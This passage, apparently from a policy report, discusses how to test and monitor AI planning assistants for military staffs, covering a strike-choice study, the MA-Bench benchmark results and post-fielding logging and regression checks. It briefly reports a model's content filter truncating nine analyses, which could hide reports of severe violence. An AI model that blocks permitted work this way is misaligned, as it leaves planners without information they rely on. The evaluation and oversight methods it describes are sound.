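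The study shows that models can behave very differently in the same situation, which is a good reason to test a model before buying it. It does not show what a staff would do with the model's suggestions. Officers might reject every strike on a hospital, or might approve one hidden in a list of 40 targets. The study's models also chose the actions themselves, which makes them more like a recommending assistant than a prompting one.

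*MA-Bench* comes closer to the work of a prompting assistant. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues gave 20 models packets of ten to twelve staff documents about invented crises and asked for a mission analysis, an early step in planning. Another model graded the analyses against 1,257 requirements that experts had written for the ten crises. The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, met 62 percent of the requirements. Across the models, six in ten unmet requirements were omissions.

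The models met 58 percent of the requirements that a single document stated outright, but only 33 percent of those they had to infer. They did worst on the commander's critical information requirements, at 31 percent, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes a model will identify what a commander still needs to know. One model's content filter cut off nine of its analyses mid-sentence. An assistant with that fault might display nothing about the reports that describe the worst violence.

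Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, which builds planning software for the Pentagon, but they published the documents, requirements and graded answers, so others can check the scores. The results don't show that officers would do better, because no officers wrote an analysis for comparison. Writing a complete analysis is harder than comparing one report with one written assumption, so a model that scores 62 percent might be a much better prompting assistant than the figure suggests. It might also miss things in that role, as it did in the test.

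Benchmarks are best used to reject unsuitable models with little effort before a trial with people. For example, a model that cannot find a stated weight limit in twelve documents is not worth testing with planners. Models that pass the benchmark still need a trial to establish whether they help planners.

### After fielding

Some evidence can only come from use, so a headquarters should log every prompt along with the report it cites, the software version, the planner's response and reason, and how long the planner took to respond. If the share of prompts that planners dismiss within two seconds rises from 10 to 60 percent over a month, the planners have probably stopped reading them, regardless of the trial results.

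The log should also record outcomes, such as whether the bridge held. These are harder to interpret, partly because nobody sees what would have happened on the other route. A cracked pier might also survive one crossing in two, so a bridge that holds does not prove that the planner was right to ignore the prompt. The log will have no entry for a prompt the assistant should have displayed but didn't, so somebody has to trace mistakes back through the reports and check whether they contained the data for a prompt.

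CSET recommends that each unit appoint an officer to document both system flaws and user mistakes, much as air forces already record mishaps. It also recommends that units using such software renew their certification regularly. Regular renewal makes sense for people as well as software, because the officers who did well in a trial may all have moved to other posts two years later.

The software needs a new test after every update. The headquarters can keep a set of old cases and run each version on them many times. If the previous version produced a prompt about the cracked pier in 18 of 20 runs and the new one does so in 11, the drop is unlikely to be chance, and the headquarters should keep the old version until it knows the cause. These runs take little effort because they need no planners. A new trial with people is necessary only if the prompts change noticeably in number, wording or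 accuracy. The headquarters should withhold some of the cases from the supplier, which could otherwise tune the software to pass them.

Behaviour can also change without an update if the assistant stores what it learns. Richard and colleagues discuss keeping a frozen copy of the approved system and periodically giving it the same live reports as the one in use. If the two start to display different prompts, the stored memory has changed the system, and someone has to judge whether it has improved. They also propose defining the conditions under which evidence expires and making a named owner responsible for the remaining uncertainty. For the bridge assistant, the approval might lapse after a year, after a change of language model, or when the headquarters moves to a region whose reports arrive in another language.
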